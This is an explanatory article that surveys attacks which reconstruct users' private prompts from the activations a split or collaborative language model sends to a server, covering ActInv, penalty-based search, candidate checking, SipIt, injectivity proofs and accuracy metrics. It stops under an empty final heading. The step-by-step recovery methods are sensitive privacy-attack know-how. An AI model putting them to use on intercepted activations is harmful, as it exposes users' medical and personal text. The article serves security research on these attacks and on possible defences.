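# Reconstructing the Input of Split Language Models by Activation Matching, and How Well Noise and Sparsification Defend Against It

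## What does a split language model reveal to its server?

A language model is a neural network that continues text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Large models need more memory and computing power than a phone or laptop has, so most people use them by sending their text to a company's servers. In split inference, the text stays on the user's device, which runs the first few layers of the network and sends the resulting array of numbers to a server that runs the remaining layers.

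The text may not stay private, because the device computes the numbers it sends from the text, and anyone who knows the function can try to work backwards. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, did this to GPT-2, a small public model, and recovered 94.20% of the words and word pieces from the numbers alone. Two possible countermeasures need little computation: before sending the numbers, the device can add random noise to them or set the smallest ones to zero. How much either helps depends on what crosses the split, who receives it, and what counts as a success.

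### From a prompt to a matrix

A tokeniser splits the prompt "Did the doctor double my dose" into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of $V$ words and word pieces (50,257 in GPT-2), and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Rare words break into several tokens, but the words here are common, so we assume one token each and write the prompt as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with $n = 6$.

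Each token number corresponds to one row of the embedding table $E$, a matrix with $V$ rows and $d$ columns. That row is the token embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. In the smallest GPT-2, $d$ is 768. Stacking the six rows gives a matrix $H_0$ of size $n \times d$. Anyone with a copy of $E$ can identify every token by matching the rows of $H_0$ to rows of $E$.

The model then passes the matrix through $Q$ blocks, $B_1$ to $B_Q$, each of which returns a new matrix of the same size. Within a block, an attention layer mixes into each row some information from the rows of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms every row on its own. The client (the user's device) holds the embedding table and the first $m$ blocks, together known as the client layers:

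$$F_C = B_m \circ \cdots \circ B_1, \qquad H = F_C(H_0).$$

The client sends $H$ to the server. Its rows, $h_1$ to $h_n$, are the activations, one vector of $d$ numbers per token. The server applies the remaining blocks, $F_S = B_Q \circ \cdots \circ B_{m+1}$, turns the result into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and picks the next token. These steps repeat, with the new token appended, until the answer is complete.

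Fan and Wang (2026) attack this protocol in *What Does the Server See?* with a method they call ActInv. Because the server generates the answer, only the user's prompt is left to protect. Fan and Wang usually leave five blocks on the client, and Qwen3-0.6B, one of the models they test, has 28 in total.

For the example prompt, a client running GPT-2 sends the server 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers instead of six token IDs. The number of rows reveals the prompt's length without any attack. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so $h_1$ depends only on "Did", $h_2$ only on "Did the", and so on. An attacker can therefore test a guess at the opening words without knowing how the sentence ends. Identifying one of 50,257 tokens takes less than 16 bits, and a row of 768 numbers can hold far more than that. This doesn't prove that the text is recoverable, but it rules out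 a lack of capacity as a reason it wouldn't be.

### Why people split models, and three ways of doing it

Fan and Wang list what each side gains from split inference. The user's device does only a small share of the computing, and the user avoids handing over raw text, which matters if the text is a medical question or a diary entry. The vendor keeps most of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) on its own machines, which matters because competitors would like to have them.

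Organisations also split models in order to train them. A small firm that wants to fine-tune a large model on its own records, that is, to train it further for a particular job, often lacks the hardware and does not want to upload the records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, set out the steps of such split training:

1. The client runs its layers on a batch of private text and sends the activations.
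2. The server runs its own layers on them.
3. One of the two parties computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text.
4. The server works backwards from the loss and returns a gradient, which tells the client how a small change in each activation would change the loss.
5. The client uses the gradient to update its layers.

In the plain two-part arrangement, the server carries out the third step, so the client has to send it the correct answers too. For a language model, these are the training text itself, shifted by one token, so the server receives the text. A U-shaped split avoids this by keeping the last layers and the loss on the client, but it doubles the traffic. Even then, the server can exploit the gradients as well as the activations during training, while inference produces no gradients. The attack framework *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) therefore has two modes,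 using activations and gradients for training and activations alone for inference.

In collaborative inference, several participants each host a run of consecutive blocks and pass their activations to the next participant. The best-known system is PETALS (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), built so that people without a data centre could run BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. At 16-bit precision, the model needs 352 GB of GPU memory, or 44 machines with 8 GB each. Compressing the weights to 8 bits halved the number of machines. A client finds a chain of other people's machines that together hold all the blocks, sends its data through them, and computes the next token itself from the last machine's output.

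A PETALS client runs no blocks, though. In the notation above, $m = 0$, so the first machine in the chain receives the token embeddings $H_0$. Recovering the tokens from them takes little more than a table lookup. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge this and advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private network.

Machines further along the chain are in the same position as the server in split inference, except that more blocks separate them from the text, so evidence about one arrangement is relevant to the other. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, treat a device and a cloud server as collaborative inference with two participants. They ran their attacks only in simulation, and gave the developers of PETALS and of LocalAI, an open-source project with a similar feature,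 60 days' notice before publishing.

### The attacker

All of these attack studies assume a passive attacker. Fan and Wang call it an honest-but-curious server, as do Qu and colleagues. The server follows the protocol correctly, but its operator keeps what arrives and tries to reconstruct the text. The operator does not tamper with the answers or send the client anything designed to draw out more information.

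This attacker is hard for the client to guard against because the exchange looks exactly like normal service and leaves nothing to detect. The attacker also doesn't need to work quickly, since, as Qu and colleagues point out, it can store the activations and reconstruct the input offline.

The threat model also assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the weights of the client layers. Given $H$, $E$ and $F_C$, the attacker tries to find a token sequence $\hat{x}$ that is as close as possible to $x$. Fan and Wang assume the server knows the weights of the entire model, but matching activations requires only the embedding table and the client layers.

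In practice, the server normally has white-box access to the client's layers. A vendor that offers split inference has trained the whole model, shipped the first layers to its customers and kept the original. One reason for splitting a model is to keep its weights proprietary, which all but guarantees that the vendor receives the activations and knows how the client computed them. With open models, the weights are public. Qu and colleagues argue that open models dominate collaborative inference because every participant needs part of the weights to do its job. A client that retrains its layers privately deprives the attacker of some of this knowledge, but split inference services don't usually work that way.

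With open weights, an eavesdropper on the connection could also mount any attack the server can. Ordinary encryption of the connection protects against the eavesdropper but not against the server, which must decrypt the activations to use them.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Suppose the attacker's result for the example prompt is "Did the doctor double the dose", with one wrong token out of six. This error is realistic. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) tested an attack on GPT-2 with ten-token prompts. Most of the attack's failures were on common function words, and it almost never missed content words.

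Position-wise token accuracy is the share of positions that hold the right token, here 5/6 or 83%. Qu and colleagues report this score.

Fan and Wang report precision and recall. Precision is the number of correct tokens divided by the number of tokens in the reconstruction, and recall is the same number divided by the number of tokens in the original. The scores depend on when a token counts as correct. If it must be in the right position, both scores are 5/6. If it only has to appear somewhere in the other text, precision rises to 100%, because both copies of "the" in the reconstruction now count as correct, while recall stays at 5/6, because "my" is missing from the reconstruction.

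ActInv outputs exactly one token per position, so counting by position would make the two totals equal, and precision would equal recall. Fan and Wang report 95.69% precision and 92.25% recall for the model Falcon3-1B on AlpacaEval, a set of general questions, so they must be counting in some other way, which they don't specify in their definition. Their percentages are probably close to token accuracy, but a gap of two or three points between their results and another group's may come from the counting alone.

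ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. When both texts have $n$ tokens, the score is the length of that series divided by $n$. For the example it is 5/6, or 0.83, the same as token accuracy. The two scores differ when a reconstruction's tokens are shifted from their original positions. For instance, "the doctor double my dose today" has no token in its original position, but five of its six tokens follow the order of the original.

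Exact-document recovery is the share of texts in which every token is reconstructed correctly. A single prompt therefore scores either one or zero, and both of these reconstructions score zero.

| Score | "Did the doctor double the dose" | "the doctor double my dose today" |
|---|---|---|
| Position-wise token accuracy | 83% | 0% |
| Precision, if a match anywhere counts | 100% | 83% |
| Recall, if a match anywhere counts | 83% | 83% |
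| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Exact-document recovery | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who read either reconstruction would know that it was about a doctor and a doubled dose. None of the scores reflects this, because each gives equal weight to "my" and "doctor".

The gap between token accuracy and exact-document recovery becomes very wide over longer texts. Politis and Pappas recovered 94.20% of tokens from 32-token passages, with GPT-2 split after the sixth of its twelve layers, but they recovered only 13.71% of the passages without an error. This is close to the 15% expected if each token had an independent 94.2% chance of being right. Exact recovery also counts trivial errors as failures. Nearly half of the reconstructions had the first token wrong, and in about a third of those cases the only error was a leading space, which a reader would not see. A defence can therefore look much better on one of these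 scores than on the other.

Perplexity measures something different, namely utility: how good the model's output remains once the client has applied a defence. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

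Researchers apply this formula in two ways, and the results can't be compared. Politis and Pappas measure how well the split-trained model itself predicts text outside its training data. Qu and colleagues generate an answer from disturbed activations and use a second model, Llama-7B, to score how predictable that answer is. Their score detects garbled output, but a fluent answer that has nothing to do with the question will still have low perplexity.

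## How does activation matching recover the text?

The server's operator has a copy of the client layers, so they can compute the activations of any text. The simplest attack is to try texts until one produces the activations the client sent. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are $50{,}257^6$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$, candidates for a six-token prompt such as "Did the doctor double my dose". At a billion guesses per second, trying them all would take about 500 billion years, and each additional token multiplies the time by 50,257.

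Fan and Wang say they avoid enumeration because of this explosion, but it only arises if the attacker guesses whole prompts. Each activation depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so an attacker could find the tokens one at a time, in order, with at most 6 × 50,257 (about 300,000) guesses. Some attacks work this way, but ActInv doesn't guess any tokens until the end.

### Adjusting numbers instead of guessing words

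Tokens are discrete, so an attacker who wrongly guesses "dose" instead of "doctor" can't adjust the guess slightly to learn how to improve it. The attacker can instead adjust the token embeddings, which consist of real numbers, by changing each number slightly and checking whether the resulting activations move closer to the observed ones.

The attacker doesn't need to test the numbers one at a time. The client layers consist of differentiable operations, so someone who knows the weights can compute the gradient of the mismatch for every number in the guess at once. Moving every number a small step against its gradient reduces the mismatch. This is gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks in the first place, except that here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The attacker is looking for

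$$\hat{H}_0^{*} = \arg\min_{\hat{H}_0} \ \mathrm{Dist}\big(F_C(\hat{H}_0),\, H\big),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of activations that the server received, $F_C$ is the client layers, and $\hat{H}_0$ is the guess at the token embeddings. ActInv does this as follows:

1. Pick $n$ rows of the embedding table at random, one for each row of $H$, and stack them into a first guess.
2. Run the guess through the client layers and measure the cosine distance between the result and $H$.
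3. Compute the gradient and adjust every number in the guess with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that sets the step size for each number separately. The learning rate, which scales the steps, is 0.01.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run 2,000 times.
5. At each position, output the token whose embedding is nearest to that row of the guess.

The cosine distance between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

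$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths make no difference.

For the example prompt and GPT-2, the attack would adjust 4,608 numbers at once, as many as the client sends. It doesn't require a second model, examples of the user's writing or knowledge of English. The search doesn't keep the guess near real tokens, and the attack doesn't use the vocabulary again until step 5.

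### A worked example with three words

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, each with an embedding of two numbers, and the client's only layer multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 0.5.

| Word | Token embedding | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| car | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |

The server receives (0, 0.5), and the attacker happens to start from the embedding of "cat". A guess $(a, b)$ produces the activation $(2a, 0.5b)$, so its cosine distance from the observed one is

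$$1 - \frac{0.5\,b}{\sqrt{4a^2 + 0.25\,b^2}}.$$

At the starting point $(1, 0)$, the cosine distance is 1. The gradient there is 0 for $a$ and −0.25 for $b$, so the first step raises $b$ and leaves $a$ unchanged. Once $b$ is positive, the gradient for $a$ becomes positive, and later steps shrink $a$. The guess turns away from "cat" until it reaches $(0, b)$ for some positive $b$, where the distance is 0. Because cosine distance ignores length, the exact value of $b$ depends on the step sizes, but "dog" is the nearest embedding for every positive $b$.

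In this example, the attacker could have divided (0, 0.5) by the two factors to get (0, 1) instead of searching. Real client layers mix the tokens and transform them nonlinearly, which such division can't undo, so the attack has to search.

### From images to text

Activation matching worked on images before anyone tried it on language models. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) showed that one malicious participant in a split network could accurately recover the input. As Qu and colleagues describe it, the attacker adjusts a trial image to reduce the sum of its total variation and the Euclidean distance between its activations and the observed ones. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and is low for photographs and high for static. The attack needs this term because many garbled images also produce activations close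 to the observed ones.

An optimised image is already the answer, but an optimised set of embeddings still has to become text. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, therefore tied the search to the vocabulary from the start. At each position, they gave every token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $z_i$, turned the scores into weights that add up to 1, and used the weighted average of all the token embeddings $e_i$ as the trial embedding:

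$$\hat{v} = \sum_{i=1}^{V} s_i\, e_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_{k=1}^{V} \exp(z_k / T)}.$$

A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the temperature $T$ controls how sharply those weights favour the token with the highest score. In the three-word vocabulary, weights of 0.2 for "cat", 0.7 for "dog" and 0.1 for "car" give the trial embedding (0.1, 0.7). The optimiser adjusts the scores, and the attack then picks the token with the highest score.

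Song and Raghunathan attempted a harder task than a split server faces. They tried to recover the set of words in a sentence, without their order, from a single vector that summarised it. Their attacks on popular sentence embedding models recovered 50% to 70% of the words. They warned that the search can go wrong when the vector comes from a deep model, because the optimisation becomes highly non-convex (the mismatch has many separate dips in which a search can get stuck) and because sentences with similar meanings can be mapped to the same point. To work around this, they used other texts to learn a linear map from the deep layer back to a shallow one, then ran the search on the shallow layer.

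When Qu and colleagues applied the softmax method to Llama-7B, it recovered 0.4% of the tokens through four layers, and none through eight or sixteen. They blame vanishing gradients. With $T = 1$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = s_i\,(e_i - \hat{v}) \cdot g, \qquad g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{v}},$$

where $L$ is the mismatch and $g$ is the gradient that the attacker would have if they adjusted the embedding directly. The trouble comes from the factor $s_i$. Llama-7B has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so if the weights start out roughly equal, each is about 1/32,000. Qu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the entries of the embedding table follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then, with high probability,

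$$\sum_{i=1}^{V} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} \right| \le 4\sigma\, \lVert g \rVert_2 .$$

For Llama-7B, they estimate that $\sigma$ is 0.025 and that the length of $g$ is mostly below 5. The 32,000 gradients then add up to at most 0.5, an average of less than 0.00002 each. A token's score must rise about 12.6 above all the others for its weight to go from 1/32,000 to 90%. At a learning rate of 0.1, an average gradient moves a score by less than two millionths per step.

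The formula also shows that the search can stall at the opposite extreme, when a wrong token gets nearly all the weight. For that token, $e_i - \hat{v}$ is close to zero because $\hat{v}$ almost equals its embedding, while $s_i$ is close to zero for every other token. All the gradients are then tiny, and the wrong token stays in place.

The proof miscalculates a variance, but correcting it raises the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at most. A more serious limitation is that small gradients only stop an optimiser whose steps shrink with the gradient. Adam rescales its steps, so it would partly make up for gradients that are small but not zero. The theorem explains well why plain gradient descent fails with softmax, but it doesn't prove that every optimiser would fail.

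Qu and colleagues and Fan and Wang all drop the softmax and adjust the embeddings directly, so the attacker works with $g$ itself. However, the guessed embeddings may then not correspond to any token. Qu and colleagues tested a plain version of this method on Llama-65B, with a random start and a nearest-embedding step at the end, and recovered only 38.5% of the tokens through 60 layers. They found that the search ended in local minima, where every small change makes the match worse even though a better match exists elsewhere. ActInv is nearly the same method. The main differences are that it inverts five blocks instead of 60, starts from real token embeddings, and uses cosine rather than Euclidean distance.

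### Different prompts give different activations

No attack could recover every prompt correctly if different prompts sometimes produced the same activations. Shared activations look possible because parts of a language model discard information. Normalisation layers, for example, rescale their input and lose its original size.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it almost never happens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem covers models of the GPT type with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth components, whose initial weights come from a continuous random distribution such as a Gaussian. After any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, it holds with probability one that

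$$x \neq x' \ \Longrightarrow\ r(x; \theta) \neq r(x'; \theta),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are prompts, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $r$ is the last block's activation for the last token.

Nikolaou and colleagues fix two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. Because the model consists of operations such as multiplication and exponentials, this function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting, such as a curve on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.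 They also show that gradient descent steps stretch and bend regions of possible weights without flattening them to zero volume, so the probability of landing in the measure-zero set is still zero after training.

The result also holds for the activations at the split. If two prompts gave the same $H$ there, the server's blocks would compute the same final activations for both, which contradicts the theorem.

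One exception is a model built to give two tokens the same embedding, since no attack could tell those tokens apart. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and training by plain gradient descent, with or without small batches of data. In practice, computers round numbers and developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, so the experiments matter as much as the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. They also tested versions of three models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, which the theorem doesn't cover, and again found no identical activations.

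### Why this doesn't guarantee recovery

Fan and Wang write that ActInv "inherits the exact recovery guarantees" of this theory. They reason that if identical activations imply identical inputs, then reducing the distance to zero must, under ideal conditions, reveal the text. Their own results show that recovery can be inexact in practice, with ActInv reaching a recall of only 92% on Falcon3-1B even without a defence.

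The theorem compares token sequences with each other, but ActInv searches all possible embeddings, most of which don't correspond to any text. A vector that isn't any token's embedding can produce the same activation as a real token's embedding.

A small example shows how this can mislead the attack. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, that token A is at −2 and token B is at 2, and that the client layer computes $f(t) = t^3 - 3t$. Then $f(-2) = -2$ and $f(2) = 2$, so the layer is injective on tokens. The client sends A, and the server receives −2. The attacker starts from B and uses gradient descent to reduce the squared difference. The guess decreases from 2 and converges to 1, where $f(1) = -2$ matches the observation exactly. The nearest token to 1 is B, so the attacker recovers the wrong token.

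Cosine distance weakens the connection further, because a distance of zero means only that the two sets of activations are proportional, not equal.

Injectivity lets the attacker check the result by running the reconstructed tokens through the client layers and comparing the output with $H$. In the example, B produces 2 rather than −2, so the attacker would notice the mistake and could start again from a different point. If the output matches exactly, the theorem implies that no other text could have produced it. ActInv, as Fan and Wang describe it, stops after looking up the nearest embeddings and doesn't make this check.

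A gradient-based search may fail to recover a prompt even when the activations uniquely determine it. Nikolaou and colleagues ran two methods on activations from GPT-2, an injective model, for 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Their own algorithm, SipIt, tests candidate tokens one position at a time and recovered every prompt exactly, in an average of 28 seconds. HardPrompts, an earlier method that uses gradients to search for whole prompts, ran for an average of 102 minutes and recovered none of them.

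Injectivity means that different prompts produce different activations, but it doesn't set a minimum distance between them, so a small amount of noise could cause one prompt to be mistaken for another. Nikolaou and colleagues address this in a second theorem. For a given opening of the text, let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the activations of any two possible next tokens. SipIt still recovers the exact text if the noise added at each position is shorter than $\Delta/2$, because the noisy activation is still closest to that of the true token. The guarantee doesn't cover longer noise, but such noise defeats the attack only if it also points towards a wrong token.

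This guarantee doesn't cover ActInv either, as the three-word vocabulary shows. Suppose the client sends "dog" and adds the noise (0.1, −0.6), so that the server receives (0.1, −0.1) instead of (0, 0.5). The noise has a length of 0.61, which is less than half the smallest distance between any two of the three activations (2.06 / 2 = 1.03), so the theorem applies. An attacker who compares the received activation with those of the three words still finds "dog" closest. But working back to the embedding gives (0.05, −0.2), which is nearest to "cat". This happens because the client layer halves the second number, so reversing the layer doubles the noise in it.

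### How much text ActInv recovers

Given these objections, the attack is not guaranteed to succeed, but it may still work well in practice. Fan and Wang tested it on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of Falcon3, with five blocks on the client and no defence. The prompts came from AlpacaEval (805 questions averaging 36 tokens) and iCliniq (7,321 patient-doctor exchanges averaging 112 tokens).

| Model | AlpacaEval precision (%) | AlpacaEval recall (%) | AlpacaEval ROUGE-L | iCliniq precision (%) | iCliniq recall (%) | iCliniq ROUGE-L |
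|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.83 | 98.54 | 0.96 | 99.81 | 98.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100.00 | 99.76 | 0.99 | 99.99 | 99.90 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.77 | 99.59 | 0.99 | 99.94 | 99.84 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.91 | 99.31 | 0.98 | 99.82 | 99.28 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.89 | 99.62 | 0.98 | 99.75 | 99.54 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.95 | 99.49 | 0.99 | 99.90 | 99.47 | 0.99 |
| Falcon3-1B | 95.69 | 92.25 | 0.90 | 96.81 | 92.10 | 0.91 |
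| Falcon3-3B | 97.89 | 95.83 | 0.95 | 98.48 | 96.17 | 0.96 |
| Falcon3-7B | 98.82 | 97.90 | 0.97 | 98.86 | 97.58 | 0.98 |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.25 | 99.14 | 0.99 | 99.20 | 99.12 | 0.99 |

Fan and Wang say that precision and recall are above 98% in nearly all cases. Both scores are above 98% in 14 of the 20 cases, and the other six are the three smaller Falcon3 models on both sets of prompts. Even in the worst case, a reader could easily follow the reconstructed text.

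The attack works about equally well on short general questions and on medical text three times as long. For each model, recall on the two sets differs by at most 0.34 percentage points. Adjusting more embeddings at once therefore doesn't seem to make the search less reliable, at least for inputs up to a paragraph long.

Fan and Wang observe that larger models tend to leak more. This is clearly true of Falcon3, where recall on AlpacaEval rises from 92% to 99% with size. In Qwen3, only the smallest model stands out, and recall shows no trend from 1.7 billion parameters upwards.

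The share of tokens in the right position is probably a little lower than the precision and recall scores, judging by the ROUGE-L column. ROUGE-L can't be lower than this share when the original and the reconstruction have the same number of tokens, because the correctly placed tokens form a common subsequence. If Fan and Wang computed ROUGE-L on tokens rather than whole words, the share on AlpacaEval is at most about 96% for Qwen3-0.6B and 90% for Falcon3-1B.

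Fan and Wang don't report how many prompts were recovered exactly, and a small difference in token accuracy changes that share a lot. For Qwen3-8B, token accuracy is about 99.3% when estimated from recall and 98% when estimated from ROUGE-L. If errors were independent, 78% of AlpacaEval prompts and 46% of iCliniq prompts would be recovered without a mistake at 99.3% accuracy, compared with 48% and 10% at 98%. These are rough estimates, because errors probably cluster in some prompts, which would leave more of the others perfect.

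### How long the attack takes

On one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for consumers, Fan and Wang measured 0.2012 seconds per token for every 100 iterations. They conclude that a 100-token prompt takes about 20 seconds for 1,000 iterations and 40 seconds for the full 2,000. The multiplication gives ten times as much:

$$0.2012 \text{ s} \times 100 \text{ tokens} \times \frac{1{,}000}{100} \approx 201 \text{ s}.$$

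For 2,000 iterations the result is 402 seconds, or nearly seven minutes.

Either the rate or the total could be wrong based on the arithmetic alone, but another of Fan and Wang's measurements suggests that it is the total. When they compared ActInv with other attacks, it took an average of 7.20 minutes per AlpacaEval prompt on Qwen3-8B. A 36-token prompt with 2,000 iterations would take 2.4 minutes at the rate of 0.2012 seconds, and 14 seconds at a rate ten times lower. The measured time is longer than either, but much closer to the first. They don't say which model they used to measure the rate, and a smaller model could explain the remaining factor of three. When they cut the prompts to a tenth of their length, the time also fell to roughly a tenth, 0.78 minutes. At that pace, a 100-token prompt on Qwen3-8B would take about 20 minutes.

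The correction makes little difference to an attacker with one target, who can afford to wait. They can also stop early, since most of the improvement comes in the first 1,000 iterations. It matters more to an operator who wants to read everyone's prompts. Keeping up with a million AlpacaEval-length prompts a day would take about 170 of these cards at 14 seconds per prompt, but 5,000 at 7.20 minutes per prompt.

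## How do other reconstruction attacks differ, and which does best?

ActInv uses the vocabulary only once, when it replaces each finished embedding with the nearest token. If that token is wrong, no later step corrects it. Other attacks use the vocabulary earlier or more often. One penalises guesses that are far from real tokens, another searches in different coordinates, two others test tokens one at a time, and another trains a classifier instead of searching.

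### Keeping the guess near real tokens

The obvious remedy for a search that matches the activations far from the true token is to penalise the guess for its distance from the true embeddings, but the attacker doesn't know them. Qu and colleagues use the distance to the nearest token embedding instead, which is never larger than the distance to the true one:

$$\min_{\hat{H}_0} \ \lVert F_C(\hat{H}_0) - H \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{t} \lVert \hat{v}_j - e_t \rVert_2^2 .$$

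Here $\hat{v}_j$ is the guessed embedding at position $j$, $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. After each step, the attack also clips each coordinate of the guess to the range of values in the corresponding column of the embedding table.

The penalty is zero at every real token, including the wrong ones, so it can't correct a search that has settled near the wrong token. In the earlier example, the client layer computes $t^3 - 3t$ and the client sends token A (at −2). Plain matching moved from the wrong token B (at 2) to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the search stops at about 1.16, slightly closer to B, because the penalty pulls it toward the nearest token, which is B.

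The penalty is more useful where the activations hardly constrain the guess. If a layer multiplied the second number of each embedding by 0.001, almost any value of that number would fit the observed activation. Plain matching would leave the number near its random starting value, while the penalty would pull it towards its value in a real token's embedding.

Qu and colleagues found that accuracy rises and then falls as the weight $\lambda$ grows. They suggest that a heavy penalty dominates the early steps and keeps the search near its starting tokens. Their default is 0.1, but they tested only values from 0 to 0.01, and accuracy had already peaked within that range. Either the default or the range may be a misprint, so anyone repeating the attack should test the weight again.

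### Checking tokens from left to right

The attacker wants tokens whose activations match the observed ones, but the token nearest to the guessed embedding isn't always the best match. Qu and colleagues therefore shortlist candidates for each position, run each one through the client layers and keep the one whose activation matches best.

They can do this one position at a time because of causal attention, the property that later tokens don't affect earlier activations. Suppose the attacker has already recovered "Did the doctor" and wants the fourth word. They run "Did the doctor double", "Did the doctor dose" and so on through the client layers, and compare only the fourth row of each result with the fourth row that the server received. In symbols, with $C_j$ as the list of candidates for position $j$,

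$$\hat{x}_j = \arg\min_{t \in C_j} \ \big\lVert F_C(\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{j-1}, t)_j - h_j \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

BERT is an older design in which every token also attends to later ones. In such a model, the fourth row would depend on the whole prompt, so the attacker would have to guess the ending to test the fourth word.

Qu and colleagues prove that, given the tokens already chosen, the best token for row $j$ is also the best choice for the first $j$ rows together, because the new token doesn't change the mismatch in earlier rows. They conclude that the method recovers the prompt perfectly if $C_j$ is the entire vocabulary. Perfect recovery also requires that no two tokens produce the same activation after the same preceding tokens, which the injectivity theorem guarantees for nearly all models.

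In the example with two tokens, checking picks A even though the search ended next to B.

Qu and colleagues think testing the whole vocabulary at every position takes too much computation for a large model. They test only the ten tokens nearest to the guessed embedding and ten that a separate language model, Llama-7B, predicts are likely to come next. The language model helps with punctuation and words such as "of", whose embeddings the search easily confuses with others. A 100-token prompt then needs at most 2,000 tests, instead of 3.2 million with Llama's full 32,000-token vocabulary.

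If the right token is on neither list, the attack picks a wrong one and tests every later token with that error in the preceding text. It can still recover the rest correctly. In an airline review that Qu and colleagues print, the first two sentences contain errors, including "pp250" for the flight number JP650, but everything after them is correct. A token's activation seems to depend mostly on the token itself, so the right candidate can still fit best after a few wrong words.

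### What the penalty and the checking each add

Qu and colleagues measured the two parts separately on Llama-65B, using 150 airline reviews. The attacker received activations that had passed through 60 layers.

| Search | Choice of token | Token accuracy (%) | Names and keywords recovered in full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | Nearest embedding | 38.5 | 4.0 |
| With the penalty | Nearest embedding | 54.9 | 19.0 |
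| Plain matching | Candidate checking | 65.1 | 26.7 |
| With the penalty | Candidate checking | 88.4 | 66.1 |

The penalty and candidate checking each help alone, but together they help more than the sum of their separate gains. The penalty adds 16 points when the attack rounds to the nearest token and 23 when it checks candidates. This is probably because checking can only find tokens on the candidate list, and a better guess puts the right token there more often.

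Names are harder to recover than ordinary words, because a name often consists of several tokens and one wrong token makes the whole name wrong. Plain matching recovered more than a third of the tokens but only one name in 25.

Recomputing activations explains only part of the gain from checking, since half of the candidates came from Llama-7B. Accuracy fell when Qu and colleagues left out Llama-7B's candidates, and fell much further when they used only those. Lengthening either list from ten to twenty candidates made almost no difference.

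### Recovering the text without a first guess

An attacker who can test enough tokens can do so directly, without first optimising embeddings for the whole prompt. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, accepts a token as soon as its activation falls within a small tolerance of the observed one, then moves to the next position. In the worst case it tries the entire vocabulary at every position.

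In practice the attack tries far fewer tokens, because it uses the gradient of the mismatch to decide which ones to test first. Testing them in random order raised the average time on GPT-2 from 28 to 3,890 seconds per prompt.

SipIt takes longer on larger models. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on two models with weights compressed to 4 bits, using 50 prompts of ten tokens each. It again made no errors, and took 112 seconds per prompt on Mistral-7B and 549 on Llama-3.1-8B. SipIt tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position on both models, but Llama's vocabulary is four times as large, so it tried roughly 270 tokens per position on Llama and 60 on Mistral.

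In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) also recover prompts one token at a time and report nearly perfect accuracy on several models with public weights. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, this attack uses a language model to rank the candidates, with the most likely continuations first. They argue that, without an injectivity guarantee, the attack has to score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token. SipIt can stop at the first match because the theorem rules out a second exact one.

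A language model's ranking helps most with predictable text. It would put an unusual surname or a password far down the list. SipIt's ranking uses the activations and doesn't depend on how natural the text is. Nikolaou and colleagues made a tenth of their GPT-2 prompts out of random tokens, and SipIt recovered those too.

### Searching in different coordinates

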